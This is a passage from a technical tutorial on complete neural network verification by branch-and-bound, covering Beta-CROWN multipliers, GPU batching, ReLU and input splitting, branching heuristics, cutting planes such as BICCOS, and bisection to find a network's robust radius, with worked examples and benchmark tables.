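CROWN's bound is the minimum over the box. Two leaves stay at −0.4, their minimisers are not counterexamples, and no ReLU remains to split.

Xu and colleagues state that the search becomes complete if linear programming detects every impossible leaf. That would remove the leaf with no inputs, but not the one with inputs from −0.5 to 0.5, where the bound is also −0.4. The linear program must also compute the minimum, and in their algorithm it does, because the verifier solves the full program whenever the fast bounds make no progress on a subproblem.

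*Beta-CROWN* (2021) instead brings the conditions into the backward pass, with one number β ≥ 0 for each split ReLU. The idea comes from Lagrange multipliers. Suppose we want a lower bound on x over the interval from −1 to 1, given that x ≥ 0. The right answer is 0, but minimising x over the whole interval gives −1. Now subtract βx. Wherever x ≥ 0, this can only lower the expression, so for any β ≥ 0,

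x ≥ x − βx = (1 − β)x.

We can now forget the condition and minimise (1 − β)x over the whole interval. The result is −|1 − β|:

| β | Expression | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5x | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −x | −1 |

Every row is a valid bound, and β = 1 gives the exact one. A poor choice of β loosens the bound but keeps it valid.

In a network, the verifier applies the same step during the backward pass. After replacing a layer's ReLU outputs with lines, it has an expression in the pre-activations z. It subtracts βz for each ReLU constrained to z ≥ 0 and adds βz for each one constrained to z ≤ 0. Both terms are at most 0 for every input in the subproblem, so the expression remains a lower bound there. The pass then continues to the previous layer. Setting every β to 0 gives ordinary CROWN.

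For the leaf with inputs from −0.5 to 0.5, the condition on the first ReLU is x + 0.5 ≥ 0, so the bound becomes the minimum of 0.6 + x − β(x + 0.5). With β = 1 this is 0.1, the exact minimum. In the impossible leaf, the conditions are x + 0.5 ≤ 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0. Using β = 1 for the first and 0 for the second gives a bound of 0.6 − x + (x + 0.5) = 1.1. Increasing both multipliers by t raises the bound by t, so the bound has no upper limit and the verifier can discard the leaf without separately checking whether it is empty.

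In a fully split leaf, the best multipliers give the exact minimum if the leaf contains any inputs, and otherwise the bound grows without limit. These facts hold for linear programs in general, and *Beta-CROWN* uses them to show that the search is complete. In practice, the verifier adjusts β together with α by gradient steps, replacing any negative β with 0. Because it takes only finitely many steps, it may stop just short of the best value, so an implementation that must settle every query still needs an exact method for the last leaves.

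Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write in *Closing the Loop* that the leading verifiers combine linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound, using multipliers for the splits.

### Bounding thousands of subproblems at once

Apart from the choice of lines, the backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications. To move back through a layer, the verifier multiplies a row of coefficients by that layer's weight matrix. The subproblems share the same weights and differ only in the bounds l and u, the sign conditions and the values of α and β, so the verifier can stack the coefficient rows of many subproblems and multiply them all by the weight matrix in one operation. Graphics processors are well suited to this kind of work, and *Beta-CROWN* handles batches of up to 4,096 subproblems on one of them.

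General-purpose linear-programming solvers are harder to run in batches on a graphics processor, so *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) introduces a specialised solver for the relaxed problems. It works on their duals and handles several hundred linear programs at once on one graphics processor. The paper's complete verifier, BaDNB, reduced average verification times by factors of up to 50 compared with earlier systems.

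The fast bounds usually need a larger tree, but each node takes far less time. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues described in the previous section, the tool that solves linear programs was BaBSR, by Bunel and colleagues. The table gives averages for the smallest of the three CIFAR-10 networks they tested, with a limit of one hour per query:

| Queries | Linear programs: branches | Time | Fast bounds: branches | Time |
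|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 585 | 522.5 s | 2,589 | 11.9 s |
| Medium | 1,471 | 1,335 s | 9,233 | 42 s |
| Hard | 1,843 | 2,875 s | 96,755 | 634 s |

On the easy queries, each branch takes about 0.9 seconds with linear programs and 0.005 seconds with the fast bounds. The hard queries are less directly comparable because 35.2% of the searches with linear programs and 13.0% of those with the fast bounds did not finish.

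At the start of a search, one subproblem cannot fill a batch. Xu and colleagues therefore let the verifier split it on several ReLUs at once, which grows the tree by several levels in one step. Once 12,000 subproblems are open, the verifier switches to the slower method of solving linear programs for them. If a linear program proves a subproblem or shows that it is infeasible, the verifier tries the parent next. If that succeeds, it removes all the parent's descendants.

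Parallel hardware only delays exponential growth in the number of subproblems. A batch of 4,096 subproblems corresponds to 12 levels of splits in a full binary tree (2^12 = 4,096). If the verifier has to split one more ReLU in every subproblem, the work doubles.

### Splitting the input instead

The verifier can also split the input box by halving the range of one coordinate. The children again cover the parent, so the soundness proof is unchanged. Each child is an ordinary box, and the verifier only has to recompute the bounds on it.

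For the example network at ε = 0.5, suppose the verifier first halves the range of x1. Where x1 ≤ 0, each pre-activation lies between −1 and 0.5, and the lower bound on the margin is 0.53. Where x1 ≥ 0, each lies between −0.5 and 1, and the bound is −0.13. The verifier then halves the range of x2 in the second box. If x2 ≥ 0, the first ReLU is stably active and z2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so

margin ≥ 1.2 − (x1 + x2) − (0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.25) = 0.95 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2.

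The minimum is −0.05, at (0.5, 0.5). By symmetry, the box with x2 ≤ 0 also has a bound of −0.05. The tree now has five nodes, as many as the completed tree of ReLU splits, but two of its leaves are still open. Halving the range of x1 once more in each of them completes the proof, with nine nodes in total.

The cause is the shape of the regions. The second ReLU changes state along the diagonal x1 = x2, which runs through the corner (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is lowest. Any axis-aligned box that includes this corner contains inputs on both sides of the diagonal, so the second ReLU remains unstable however small the box is. For a square box of side s, the bound is s/2 below the true minimum. At ε = 0.59 the true minimum is only 0.02, so a square box at this corner would have to be less than 0.04 wide to be verified. With ReLU splits, the same five nodes are enough.

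Input splitting can also run forever. If the minimum margin is positive, sufficiently small boxes always have positive bounds, so the search finishes. But if the margin reaches 0 at a single input, the verifier may keep halving the boxes around that input without testing it. Bunel and colleagues give a general version of branch-and-bound that computes the minimum margin and stops when its upper and lower bounds differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

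Nevertheless, input splitting is often the better choice for networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs produces 32 boxes. After a few more rounds the boxes are small, and many of the network's 300 ReLUs may be stable in each one. Bunel and colleagues add that input splitting never creates an infeasible subproblem, and that smaller input ranges make it easy to tighten the bounds in every layer. A ReLU split, by contrast, may do little to tighten the bounds in the layers before it.

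Halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image once would produce 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236. Choosing which coordinate to halve also takes longer when there are more inputs. One rule that Bunel and colleagues tested estimates bounds for the two halves that each possible split would produce, then selects the coordinate whose worse half has the highest bound. Its running time grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. ReLU splitting is also exponential in the worst case, but in the number of unstable ReLUs, which may be much smaller than the total number of ReLUs. De Palma and colleagues cite evidence that ReLU splitting is preferable for convolutional networks with around a thousand neurons.

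Among early tools, ReluVal splits the input, and its successor Neurify splits ReLUs. A verifier can also split other quantities in the computation. CLIPPER, an algorithm by Akinwande and colleagues, verifies neural networks that control a physical system over a series of time steps. It splits ReLUs in the controller and also divides the range of the system's state at intermediate steps, which tightens the approximation of the system's nonlinear dynamics.

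### Finding counterexamples during the search

Branch-and-bound would eventually find a counterexample even without an attack, since a fully split leaf that contains one has a minimum of 0 or less. But reaching such a leaf can require many splits, and a successful attack ends the search immediately. Verifiers therefore look for counterexamples before the first split and throughout the search.

Ferrari and colleagues test the input that minimises the linear bound as a candidate counterexample. Finding this input takes almost no extra work. A candidate from a later subproblem may violate some of that subproblem's split conditions and still be valid, because any input in the original ε-ball with a margin of 0 or less refutes the query.

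This method can succeed where a gradient attack gets stuck. In the first section, the attack at ε = 0.75 stopped at (−0.3, 0.1), where the margin is flat. The upper line of each ReLU has a slope of 1/2 even there, so the relaxed margin falls as x1 increases and reaches its minimum on the right edge of the ball. A gradient attack can also succeed where this method fails, because it follows the real network's margin downhill, while the minimiser of a loose relaxation may be far from any counterexample. It is therefore sensible to use both.

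*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes a verifier that searches for adversarial examples before and during branch-and-bound. It first runs a 40-step PGD attack. During branch-and-bound, it tests the minimisers of the lower bounds and repeatedly runs a second gradient attack with randomly chosen step sizes and momentum, stopping this attack early if success looks unlikely. If all these attempts fail, the paper counts the network as "empirically robust" on that image, which is a weaker claim than verified robustness.

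The order in which the verifier explores the tree also affects how soon it finds a counterexample when the property is false. The verifier can stop at the first counterexample, so exploring the right branch early may save most of the work. When the property holds, the verifier must close every branch, and it processes the same nodes in any order if its choice of splits within a subproblem does not depend on that order.

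*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) introduces Oliva, which first explores the open subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample. One variant adds randomness to the order. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) also prioritizes subproblems likely to contain a counterexample, using a method similar to Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against those explored less. If a candidate from a promising subproblem is not a counterexample, the verifier splits that subproblem further.

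A subproblem can look likely to contain a counterexample when it has none. In the example at ε = 0.5, node 3 has a bound of −0.3 and looks more likely to contain one than node 2, but neither does. The low bound comes entirely from the relaxation of the second ReLU. Searching such a subproblem for a counterexample may waste time but cannot cause a wrong result, because the verifier reports a proof only after it has closed every branch.

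## Choosing the next split and learning from closed branches

Branch-and-bound gives the same verdict regardless of which unstable ReLU it splits and which subproblem it opens next, but these choices can change the size of the search tree by orders of magnitude. The facts a verifier records when it closes a branch can do the same.

Adding a third ReLU to the example network shows how a poor first split adds work. Let z3 = x2 and add 0.1 · ReLU(z3) to B's score, so that the margin becomes 1.2 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) − 0.1 · ReLU(z3). At ε = 0.5 the minimum margin is 0.15, so the property holds, but the root bound is −0.35. If the verifier splits z1, and then z2 on the side where z1 ≥ 0, it finishes with five nodes as before. If it splits z3 first and keeps the root's l and u, both children stay open and each needs its own five-node tree, for a total of 11 nodes. Each useless split at the top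 of a tree roughly doubles the work, so ten of them would multiply it by about 1,024.

### Scoring the unstable ReLUs

Bunel and colleagues designed a score, BaBSR, for convolutional networks with many inputs, where earlier splitting rules either took too long or chose badly. It uses numbers that a backward pass provides anyway. At z = 0, the upper line of an unstable ReLU lies −lu/(u − l) above the true output. If the ReLU's output has coefficient −c in the margin, with c > 0, the line's constant term lowers the bound by

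c · (−lu)/(u − l).

A split removes this term, so BaBSR gives higher scores to ReLUs for which it is large. The full score also corrects for the neuron's bias, because the slope that multiplies the bias changes from u/(u − l) to 1 in one child and 0 in the other. If the output's coefficient is positive, the backward pass uses a lower line through the origin and the term above is 0.

In the network with three ReLUs, z1 and z2 each score 0.5, and z3 scores 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. BaBSR therefore splits z1 or z2 first and avoids the 11-node tree.

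Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, compared BaBSR in Marabou with Pseudo-Impact, a rule that favours ReLUs whose earlier splits had the most effect. With 30 minutes per query, BaBSR solved 1,192 of 2,355 queries and Pseudo-Impact solved 1,174. BaBSR solved more queries on an MNIST network with 20 layers of 20 neurons (183 of 500, against 130), while Pseudo-Impact solved more on one with two layers of 256 (405 against 370).

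Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses BaBSR's estimates to shortlist ReLUs, then computes actual bounds for both children of each candidate before choosing one. A common rule is to take the ReLU whose worse child has the highest bound. A shortlist of m candidates requires 2m additional bounds, which a GPU can compute in one batch. De Palma and colleagues introduced FSB in BaDNB, the verifier that reduced average verification times by factors of up to 50, though that speedup also reflects its faster bounding method. FSB is now the standard rule in α,β-CROWN.

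### Indirect effects

BaBSR counts only the error that a ReLU passes to the margin through fixed coefficients. Splitting a ReLU in an early layer also tightens l and u for later ReLUs, which shrinks their triangles. *DEEPSPLIT*, by Henriksen and Lomuscio, adds this indirect effect to the score.

Their bounding method tracks how much error each ReLU contributes to every later neuron. The direct score of a ReLU n is the error it contributes to the output in the unfavourable direction. For the indirect score, suppose n contributes an error e to the upper bound u of a later ReLU m. The ratio r = e/u then estimates how much of m's own error would disappear if the verifier split n. If n's error lowers m's lower bound l instead, the ratio is e/l. The total score is

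s(n) = direct(n) + sum over later ReLUs m of r(n, m) · s(m).

The verifier computes these scores from the last hidden layer backwards, since each score depends on those in later layers. If m has a score of 0.8 and an upper bound of 2, and n contributes 0.5 to that bound, then r = 0.5/2 = 0.25 and n's score increases by 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. With a small change, the formula also scores inputs, so DeepSplit can choose between halving an input's range and splitting a ReLU.

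Henriksen and Lomuscio tested the indirect score separately on an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons, using a time limit of 1,800 seconds. The tool solved 75 queries with or without the score, but using it reduced the number of branches from 174,040 to 8,643 and the time from 430 to 32 seconds.

The speed-ups for the complete tool are larger, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of splitting because DeepSplit also had better bounds than its predecessors. On three fully connected MNIST networks, DeepSplit was 90 times as fast as the verifier VeriNet and 157 times as fast as another, nnenum. On four convolutional networks, the factors were 12.3 and 7.4. In the test on the two-layer network, removing DeepSplit's backward bounding pass made it 176 times slower, a far greater slowdown than removing the indirect score caused.

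### Looking more than one split ahead

Testing only one split at a time can still miss a difference between two choices. In the network with three ReLUs, the worse child has a bound of −0.35 whether z1 or z3 is split, so the two score equally. But splitting z1 and then z2 gives every leaf a positive bound, while splitting z3 and then z1 leaves two of the four leaves with negative bounds.

The lookahead method of Davis and colleagues works as follows:

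1. Select a few candidates with a cheap score.
2. For each candidate, simulate the split, and in each child simulate another split that an ordinary rule chooses.
3. Compute bounds after every simulated split, score the results and restore the verifier's original state.
4. Make the split with the best combined score.

In this scheme, FSB is depth-one lookahead that shortlists candidates with BaBSR and tries them at every decision. Davis and colleagues use depth-two lookahead, but only near the top of the tree, and then return to an ordinary rule. With 10 candidates, each depth-two decision needs 60 bounds, because every candidate has two children and four grandchildren.

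In Marabou, the score favours balanced splits. If a split stabilises a ReLUs in one child and b in the other, it scores ab/(a + b + 1). A split that stabilises nine ReLUs in one child and one in the other scores 0.8, while a split that stabilises five in each scores 2.3. At depth two, the verifier applies the formula to the grandchildren first and then to the resulting scores. In α,β-CROWN, the score is S0 + 0.5 · S⁺S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻ + 1), where S0 measures the immediate tightening of bounds and S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores in the two children.

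| Verifier and ordinary rule | Time limit | Queries | Solved without lookahead | Solved with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, BaBSR | 30 min | 2,355 | 1,192 | 1,228 |
| Marabou, Pseudo-Impact | 30 min | 2,355 | 1,174 | 1,201 |
| α,β-CROWN, FSB | 200–450 s | 1,072 | 617 | 619 |

The paper's headline gain of 57% comes from one benchmark in the first row, where the number solved rose from 30 to 47 of 235. Changing the depth setting from five to four, six or eight reduced that number to 36. Over all the Marabou queries, the gain was 2% to 3%. In α,β-CROWN, the benefit was mainly speed. On proofs that needed branch-and-bound, the average time fell by 8% to 22%, depending on the network.

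Simulated splits can also prove facts about other ReLUs. The two children cover the parent, so the smaller of their lower bounds on a pre-activation is also valid in the parent. Suppose the margin of the original two-ReLU example feeds into a further ReLU at ε = 0.5. The root bound of −0.3 leaves that ReLU unstable, but the leaves after splits on z1 and z2 all have bounds of at least 0.2, so the ReLU is active throughout the ball. Marabou uses such results, which reduced its average time from 148 to 115 seconds on a benchmark of networks from computer systems. Davis and colleagues left these results out of α,β-CROWN, considering them unsound because the verifier's adjustable lines can loosen some bounds after a split. However, a looser bound that is valid in both children is still valid in the parent, though it may be too loose to be useful.

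### Learning a splitting rule from earlier queries

None of these rules uses information from earlier queries. *Learning to Split*, from December 2025, trains a rule on some queries about a network and applies it to others. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to make choices that earn more reward. The program receives the bounds l and u and the scores of several existing rules for each candidate ReLU, as well as the depth of the subproblem and the number of ReLUs still unfixed. It then chooses a ReLU and which of its two phases to explore first.

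The reward for a split is a penalty for the size of the tree below it. The penalty is the number of splits made in that subtree divided by 2^k − 1, the number of internal nodes in a full tree when k ReLUs are unfixed. With k = 10, a subtree that closes after 31 splits gets a penalty of 31/1,023, or about 0.03. A constant penalty per split had guided the search poorly.

Learning from nothing took too long, so the program first imitated existing rules and then experimented. Training took about two hours and used roughly 5% of the queries. The researchers trained one program for the ACAS Xu safety properties and another for robustness queries on a single ACAS Xu network. In the tests, which had a limit of one hour, Pseudo-Impact chose the first three splits for every method:

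| Rule | Safety: solved of 170 | Mean time | Robustness: solved of 2,970 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 s | 2,848 | 328 s |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 2,794 | 377 s |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 2,826 | 349 s |
| Pseudo-Impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 2,407 | 750 s |

Polarity, which picks ReLUs whose bounds are nearly balanced around 0, was the fastest of the older rules on both query sets. The learned rule's mean time was 10% lower than Polarity's on the safety queries and 6% lower on the robustness queries, with undecided queries counted as one hour. The paper also reports a 56% saving, but that is relative to Pseudo-Impact. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so the results do not show whether a learned rule would help with image classifiers.

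### Which subproblem to open next

A breadth-first search opens the oldest subproblem, and a depth-first search opens the newest. Depth-first search needs little memory because it keeps at most one waiting sibling per level. A verifier can also open the subproblem with the lowest bound. This suits a verifier that has to compute the value of the minimum margin, because the lowest open bound is the bound for the whole ball, and only work on that subproblem can raise it.

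The order in which branches are explored hardly matters for a proof, which has to close every branch, but a refutation can stop at the first counterexample. Suppose that attacks find nothing near the root and a counterexample turns up in only one branch, 20 splits deep. A search that goes straight to that branch computes 40 bounds, while a breadth-first search may compute more than a million before reaching it.

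Oliva, the order-leading method from *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, ranks each open subproblem by

λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/pmin,

where K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p is the subproblem's negative bound and pmin is the lowest bound. The first term favours deep subproblems because they contain fewer relaxed ReLUs, so a negative bound there is more likely to reflect a real counterexample. With the default λ = 0.5 and 6,244 ReLUs, however, 20 levels of depth add less than 0.002 to the score. The default is therefore close to opening the lowest bound first.

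The greedy version always follows the higher score. A second version is based on simulated annealing, an optimisation method that begins with many random moves and gradually makes fewer. At each fork, it makes a random choice with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the difference between the two scores and T starts at 1 and falls by 1% per step. For Δ = 0.2, this probability is 82% at the start and below 2% after 300 steps. Because the choices are random, repeated runs can find counterexamples that one fixed order misses.

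The paper compared Oliva with a breadth-first search that used the same bounds and splitting rule, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. On queries that both refuted, Oliva's median speed-up was about 2.5 on one CIFAR-10 network and 3 on a deeper one. On queries that both verified, the times were about equal, as expected. In a smaller test on 25 queries, the average speed-up stayed between 3.4 and 4.7 for all values of λ from 0 to 1, so ranking by depth alone or by bound alone worked nearly as well as combining them.

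Greedy Oliva solved 539 of 690 queries, and the breadth-first search solved 276. If the two differed only in search order, nearly all the additional results should be refutations. But in a later test on the same five networks, *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* recorded 284 proofs and only 44 refutations by Oliva among 500 queries, so something other than the order may have contributed. In that test, α,β-CROWN produced 364 proofs and 7 refutations. Oliva thus found many more counterexamples but fewer proofs, although the two tools also differ in how they compute bounds.

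The same paper introduces BMiner, which skips subproblems along a path. Bounds usually rise with each split, so BMiner extrapolates to the depth at which the bound should become positive. If the bound is −0.6 at the root and −0.4 after four splits, it next tries the subproblem 12 splits from the root. It then moves forwards or backwards along the path to find where the bound changes sign, and queues the siblings it passed.

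The faster of its two versions took 17% to 29% less time than α,β-CROWN on average, depending on the network. It saved 45% on the best query and was 17% slower on the worst. Skipping alone cannot save much more than half of the running time, because a proof tree with n leaves has n − 1 internal nodes and the verifier still has to bound every leaf.

### Conflict clauses and cutting planes

In ordinary branch-and-bound, closing one branch has no effect on the others. A verifier can do better by recording which combination of ReLU phases it has ruled out.

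In the version of the two-ReLU network with 0.8 subtracted from both pre-activations, no input makes both ReLUs active at ε = 0.5. NeuralSAT, a verifier built like a SAT solver, gives each ReLU a variable (here v1 and v2) that is true when the ReLU is active. A solver of this kind can record that both can't be active as the clause "not v1 or not v2". If the search later makes v1 true, the clause makes v2 false, and the verifier doesn't need to bound the case where both are active. It can sometimes reuse clauses at a different ε, as the next section explains.

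In the tests of Oliva, NeuralSAT solved 343 of the 690 queries and α,β-CROWN solved 307. This difference does not measure the benefit of learned clauses, because the tools also differ in other ways and the stated hardware was an eight-core processor, without the graphics processor that α,β-CROWN normally uses.

The mixed-integer encoding can express the same fact as an inequality. Its variable a is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, so the impossible pair gives

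a1 + a2 ≤ 1.

Such an inequality is called a cutting plane, or cut. It tightens the relaxation, in which each a can take any value from 0 to 1, without removing any valid choice of whole numbers. For example, if A's score is lowered to 0.25, the margin becomes 0.25 − y1 − y2. Each ReLU has bounds l = −1.8 and u = 0.2. At the input (0.5, 0), both pre-activations are −0.3 and both true outputs are 0, but the relaxation allows y1 = y2 = 0.15 with a1 = a2 = 0.75. The resulting bound is −0.05, which is too low to prove that the margin is positive. The cut excludes this point because 0.75 + 0.75 is more than 1. Since each y is at most 0.2a, the cut also gives y1 + y2 ≤ 0.2, which raises the bound to 0.05, the exact minimum. The clause does not tighten the relaxation in this way, because it applies only after the search has fixed one of the two ReLUs.

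An integer-programming solver can find this cut without any search. The encoding requires 0 ≤ y ≤ z + 1.8(1 − a), so a ≤ 1 + z/1.8. Adding the two inequalities gives

a1 + a2 ≤ 2 + (2x1 − 1.6)/1.8 ≤ 1.67,

because x1 is at most 0.5. Both variables are whole numbers, so their sum is at most 1.

GCP-CROWN takes cuts from such a solver and uses them on a graphics processor. In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) explain that GCP-CROWN accepts any linear inequality over pre-activations, outputs and the variables a, in any layers. It adds each cut to the backward pass with a non-negative multiplier, much as MN-BaB does with joint constraints over several neurons. Its weakness is its dependence on the solver. On networks with 5 to 30 million parameters, the solver could not finish its first linear program in 200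 seconds, so it produced no cuts.

### Cuts from verified subproblems

The method of Zhou and colleagues, BICCOS, gets its cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has closed a subproblem in which the ReLUs in a set P are active and those in a set N are inactive. Inside this subproblem, every a in P is 1 and every a in N is 0. For any other choice of phases, at least one of these values differs, so

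(sum of a over P) − (sum of a over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of ReLUs in P. For two active ReLUs this is a1 + a2 ≤ 1, and for two inactive ones it is a1 + a2 ≥ 1.

The closed subproblem can contain inputs. In the original example at ε = 0.5, both ReLUs are active at (0.5, 0), and the verifier closes the subproblem where both are active because its bound is 0.2. The cut a1 + a2 ≤ 1 then excludes these inputs, but the verifier has already proved the margin positive for all of them, so the cut removes no counterexamples.

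Such cuts rarely help in their original form within the tree that produced them, because every other branch already differs from the closed one in at least one split and so satisfies the cut. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut. Suppose that in the network with three ReLUs the verifier splits z3 first and then closes the subproblem with all three ReLUs active. The cut is a1 + a2 + a3 ≤ 2, which has no effect where z3 ≤ 0 because a3 is 0 there. But the bound is still 0.15 if the verifier drops the condition on z3, so the shorter cut a1 + a2 ≤ 1 is also valid. The shorter cut raises the bound from −0.3 to 0.2 where z3 ≤ 0 and closes that half of the tree, which would otherwise have needed four more nodes.

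To decide which conditions to drop, BICCOS records how much each split improved the bound. It keeps the splits whose multipliers are positive, removes the least useful of the rest and computes the bound again. If the bound is still high enough for a proof, BICCOS adds the shorter cut to every open subproblem. It can also merge cuts. For example, a1 + a2 ≤ 1 and a1 − a2 ≤ 0 imply a1 ≤ ½, so a1 must be 0.

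A cut on two ReLUs rules out a quarter of all phase combinations, while a cut on 20 rules out about one in a million. BICCOS searches breadth-first because subproblems near the root fix the fewest ReLUs, so their cuts rule out the most combinations. When branches share cuts, the search order can affect how long a proof takes.

The table gives the percentage of images verified. The time limit was 200 seconds per image for the first three networks and the competition's limits for the last two. All methods used FSB to choose splits, and the BICCOS column includes solver cuts where the network was small enough.

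| Network and data set | β-CROWN, no cuts | GCP-CROWN, solver cuts | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CNN-A-Adv, CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 45.5 | 48.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CNN-B-Adv, CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100 networks | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet networks | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

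On the second network, the average number of subproblems fell from 63,810 without cuts to 28,559 with solver cuts and 9,903 with BICCOS. On a set of 30 queries about smaller CIFAR-10 networks, the search verified 26 with both kinds of cut, compared with 25 with solver cuts alone, 22 with BICCOS cuts alone and 20 without cuts.

BICCOS can also grow several shallow trees with different first splits before the main search, since a cut from one tree may be useful in another. This step had little effect in Zhou and colleagues' measurements, although they credit it with a significant improvement. The share verified rose from 52.0% to 52.5% on CNN-B-Adv and fell from 62.5% to 61.5% on the CIFAR-100 networks.

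### The cost of better choices

All these methods take extra time at each node, and a simpler verifier could use that time to process more nodes. If a method makes each node c times as slow and divides the number of nodes by r, it saves time only when r is greater than c. For DeepSplit's indirect score, r was much greater than c in the comparison on the two-layer MNIST network, where each branch took about 1.5 times as long but there were 20 times fewer branches.

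Lookahead can take more time than it saves on easy queries. Davis and colleagues report one that Marabou solved in 0.22 seconds without lookahead and 2.48 seconds with it, because the simulations took 2.17 seconds. On a hard query, 7 seconds of lookahead reduced the total from 538 to 66 seconds. These results support using slow branching rules mainly near the root, where there are few decisions and each one affects the whole tree below it.

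Solver cuts most clearly hurt performance on large networks. On the CIFAR-100 networks, GCP-CROWN received no cuts from the solver and verified the same 119 of 200 images as β-CROWN, but took 19.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.5 for β-CROWN. BICCOS verified 125 in an average of 12.7 seconds. Its preliminary trees take 2 to 10 seconds, and shortening cuts adds 3 to 20 seconds over a hard query.

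A learned rule must also save enough time to make up for its training. Compared with Polarity, the rule from *Learning to Split* saved about 79 seconds per safety query and 21 seconds per robustness query. At those rates, it takes about 90 safety queries or 350 robustness queries to make up for two hours of training. That is worthwhile for someone who checks thousands of properties of one network, but not for a single query.

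## Finding the largest verified radius by binary search

Every query so far has fixed ε in advance, but often we want to know how large a change the network tolerates. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of finding the smallest change to an image that makes a network mistake a person for a stop sign. We can narrow down this size by running a verifier at several values of ε, even if it only returns "verified" or "refuted".

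### The robust radius and its two bounds

The robust radius ε* at a reference input x0 is the infimum, or greatest lower bound, of the values of ε at which a counterexample exists:

ε* = inf {ε ≥ 0 : some x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε is a counterexample}.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. Under it, ε* is the distance from x0 to the nearest counterexample, which is 0.6 for the example network. If the network misclassifies x0, ε* is 0. If no input is a counterexample, the set is empty and ε* is infinite by convention. Other papers call ε* the critical ε or the minimum adversarial distortion.

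In practice we usually know only bounds on the robust radius ε*. The lower bound is the verified radius, the largest ε at which a verifier has proved the property. The upper bound is the smallest refuted ε, the lowest value at which someone has found a counterexample. The robust radius depends only on the network and the reference input, whereas the bounds also depend on the verifier and its time limit. If a verifier has proved the property at 0.5 and refuted it at 0.75, the verified radius is 0.5, but the network may well be robust at 0.55.

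Because a tie counts as a counterexample here and the margin is continuous, a nearest counterexample exists at distance exactly ε*. The property therefore holds for every ε below ε* and fails at ε*, so there is no largest ε at which it holds. Tjeng and colleagues count a point as a counterexample only if a rival class scores strictly higher, so under their rule the example network is robust at 0.6. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Margin*, reach the same result by excluding the boundary from the ball, which removes the tie at (0.6, 0).

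### Why one verdict settles many values of ε

If ε1 is smaller than ε2, the ball of radius ε1 around x0 lies inside the ball of radius ε2. So if the margin is positive throughout the larger ball, it is also positive throughout the smaller one, and any counterexample in the smaller ball is also in the larger one.

The property is therefore monotone in ε. Proving it at ε = 0.5 also proves it for every smaller ε, and refuting it at ε = 0.75 also refutes it for every larger ε. The argument uses only the nesting of the balls, so it works for any norm and for other input sets that grow with a single number, such as the range of brightness changes described earlier.

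A verifier's success need not be monotone in the radius. It may time out at 0.55 and then finish a proof at 0.56, for instance because it chooses better splits. The proof at 0.56 also establishes robustness at 0.55.

### The bisection algorithm

1. Choose a precision δ. Find a value L at which the property holds and a value U at which it fails.
2. If U − L is at most δ, stop. L is the verified radius and U the smallest refuted ε.
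3. Otherwise, query the verifier at the midpoint m = (L + U)/2.
4. If the result is verified, set L = m. If it is refuted, set U = m. Return to step 2.

We can start with L = 0 after running the network once on x0 to check that it classifies x0 correctly. For U, we can try an attack on a large ball. With pixels scaled between 0 and 1, the ball with ε = 1 contains every valid image, so U = 1 works unless the network gives all images the same class. We can also start with a small ε and double it until a query fails. If ε* is 0.03, doubling from 0.01 gives proofs at 0.01 and 0.02 and a counterexample at 0.04, so bisection can start with L = 0.02 and U = 0.04.

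Each query halves the interval, so n queries reduce its width to (U − L)/2^n. The number required is

log2((U − L)/δ), rounded up,

as Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019), in *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, state. Narrowing an interval of width 1 to 0.001 takes 10 queries, and narrowing it to 0.000001 takes 20.

For the example network, let L = 0, U = 1 and δ = 1/32 = 0.03125. The formula gives log2(32) = 5 queries:

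| Query | ε | Lowest margin | Result | Nodes | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | verified | 5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.3 | refuted | 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | −0.05 | refuted | 1 | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.075 | verified | 5 | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.59375 | 0.0125 | verified | 5 | 0.59375 to 0.625 |

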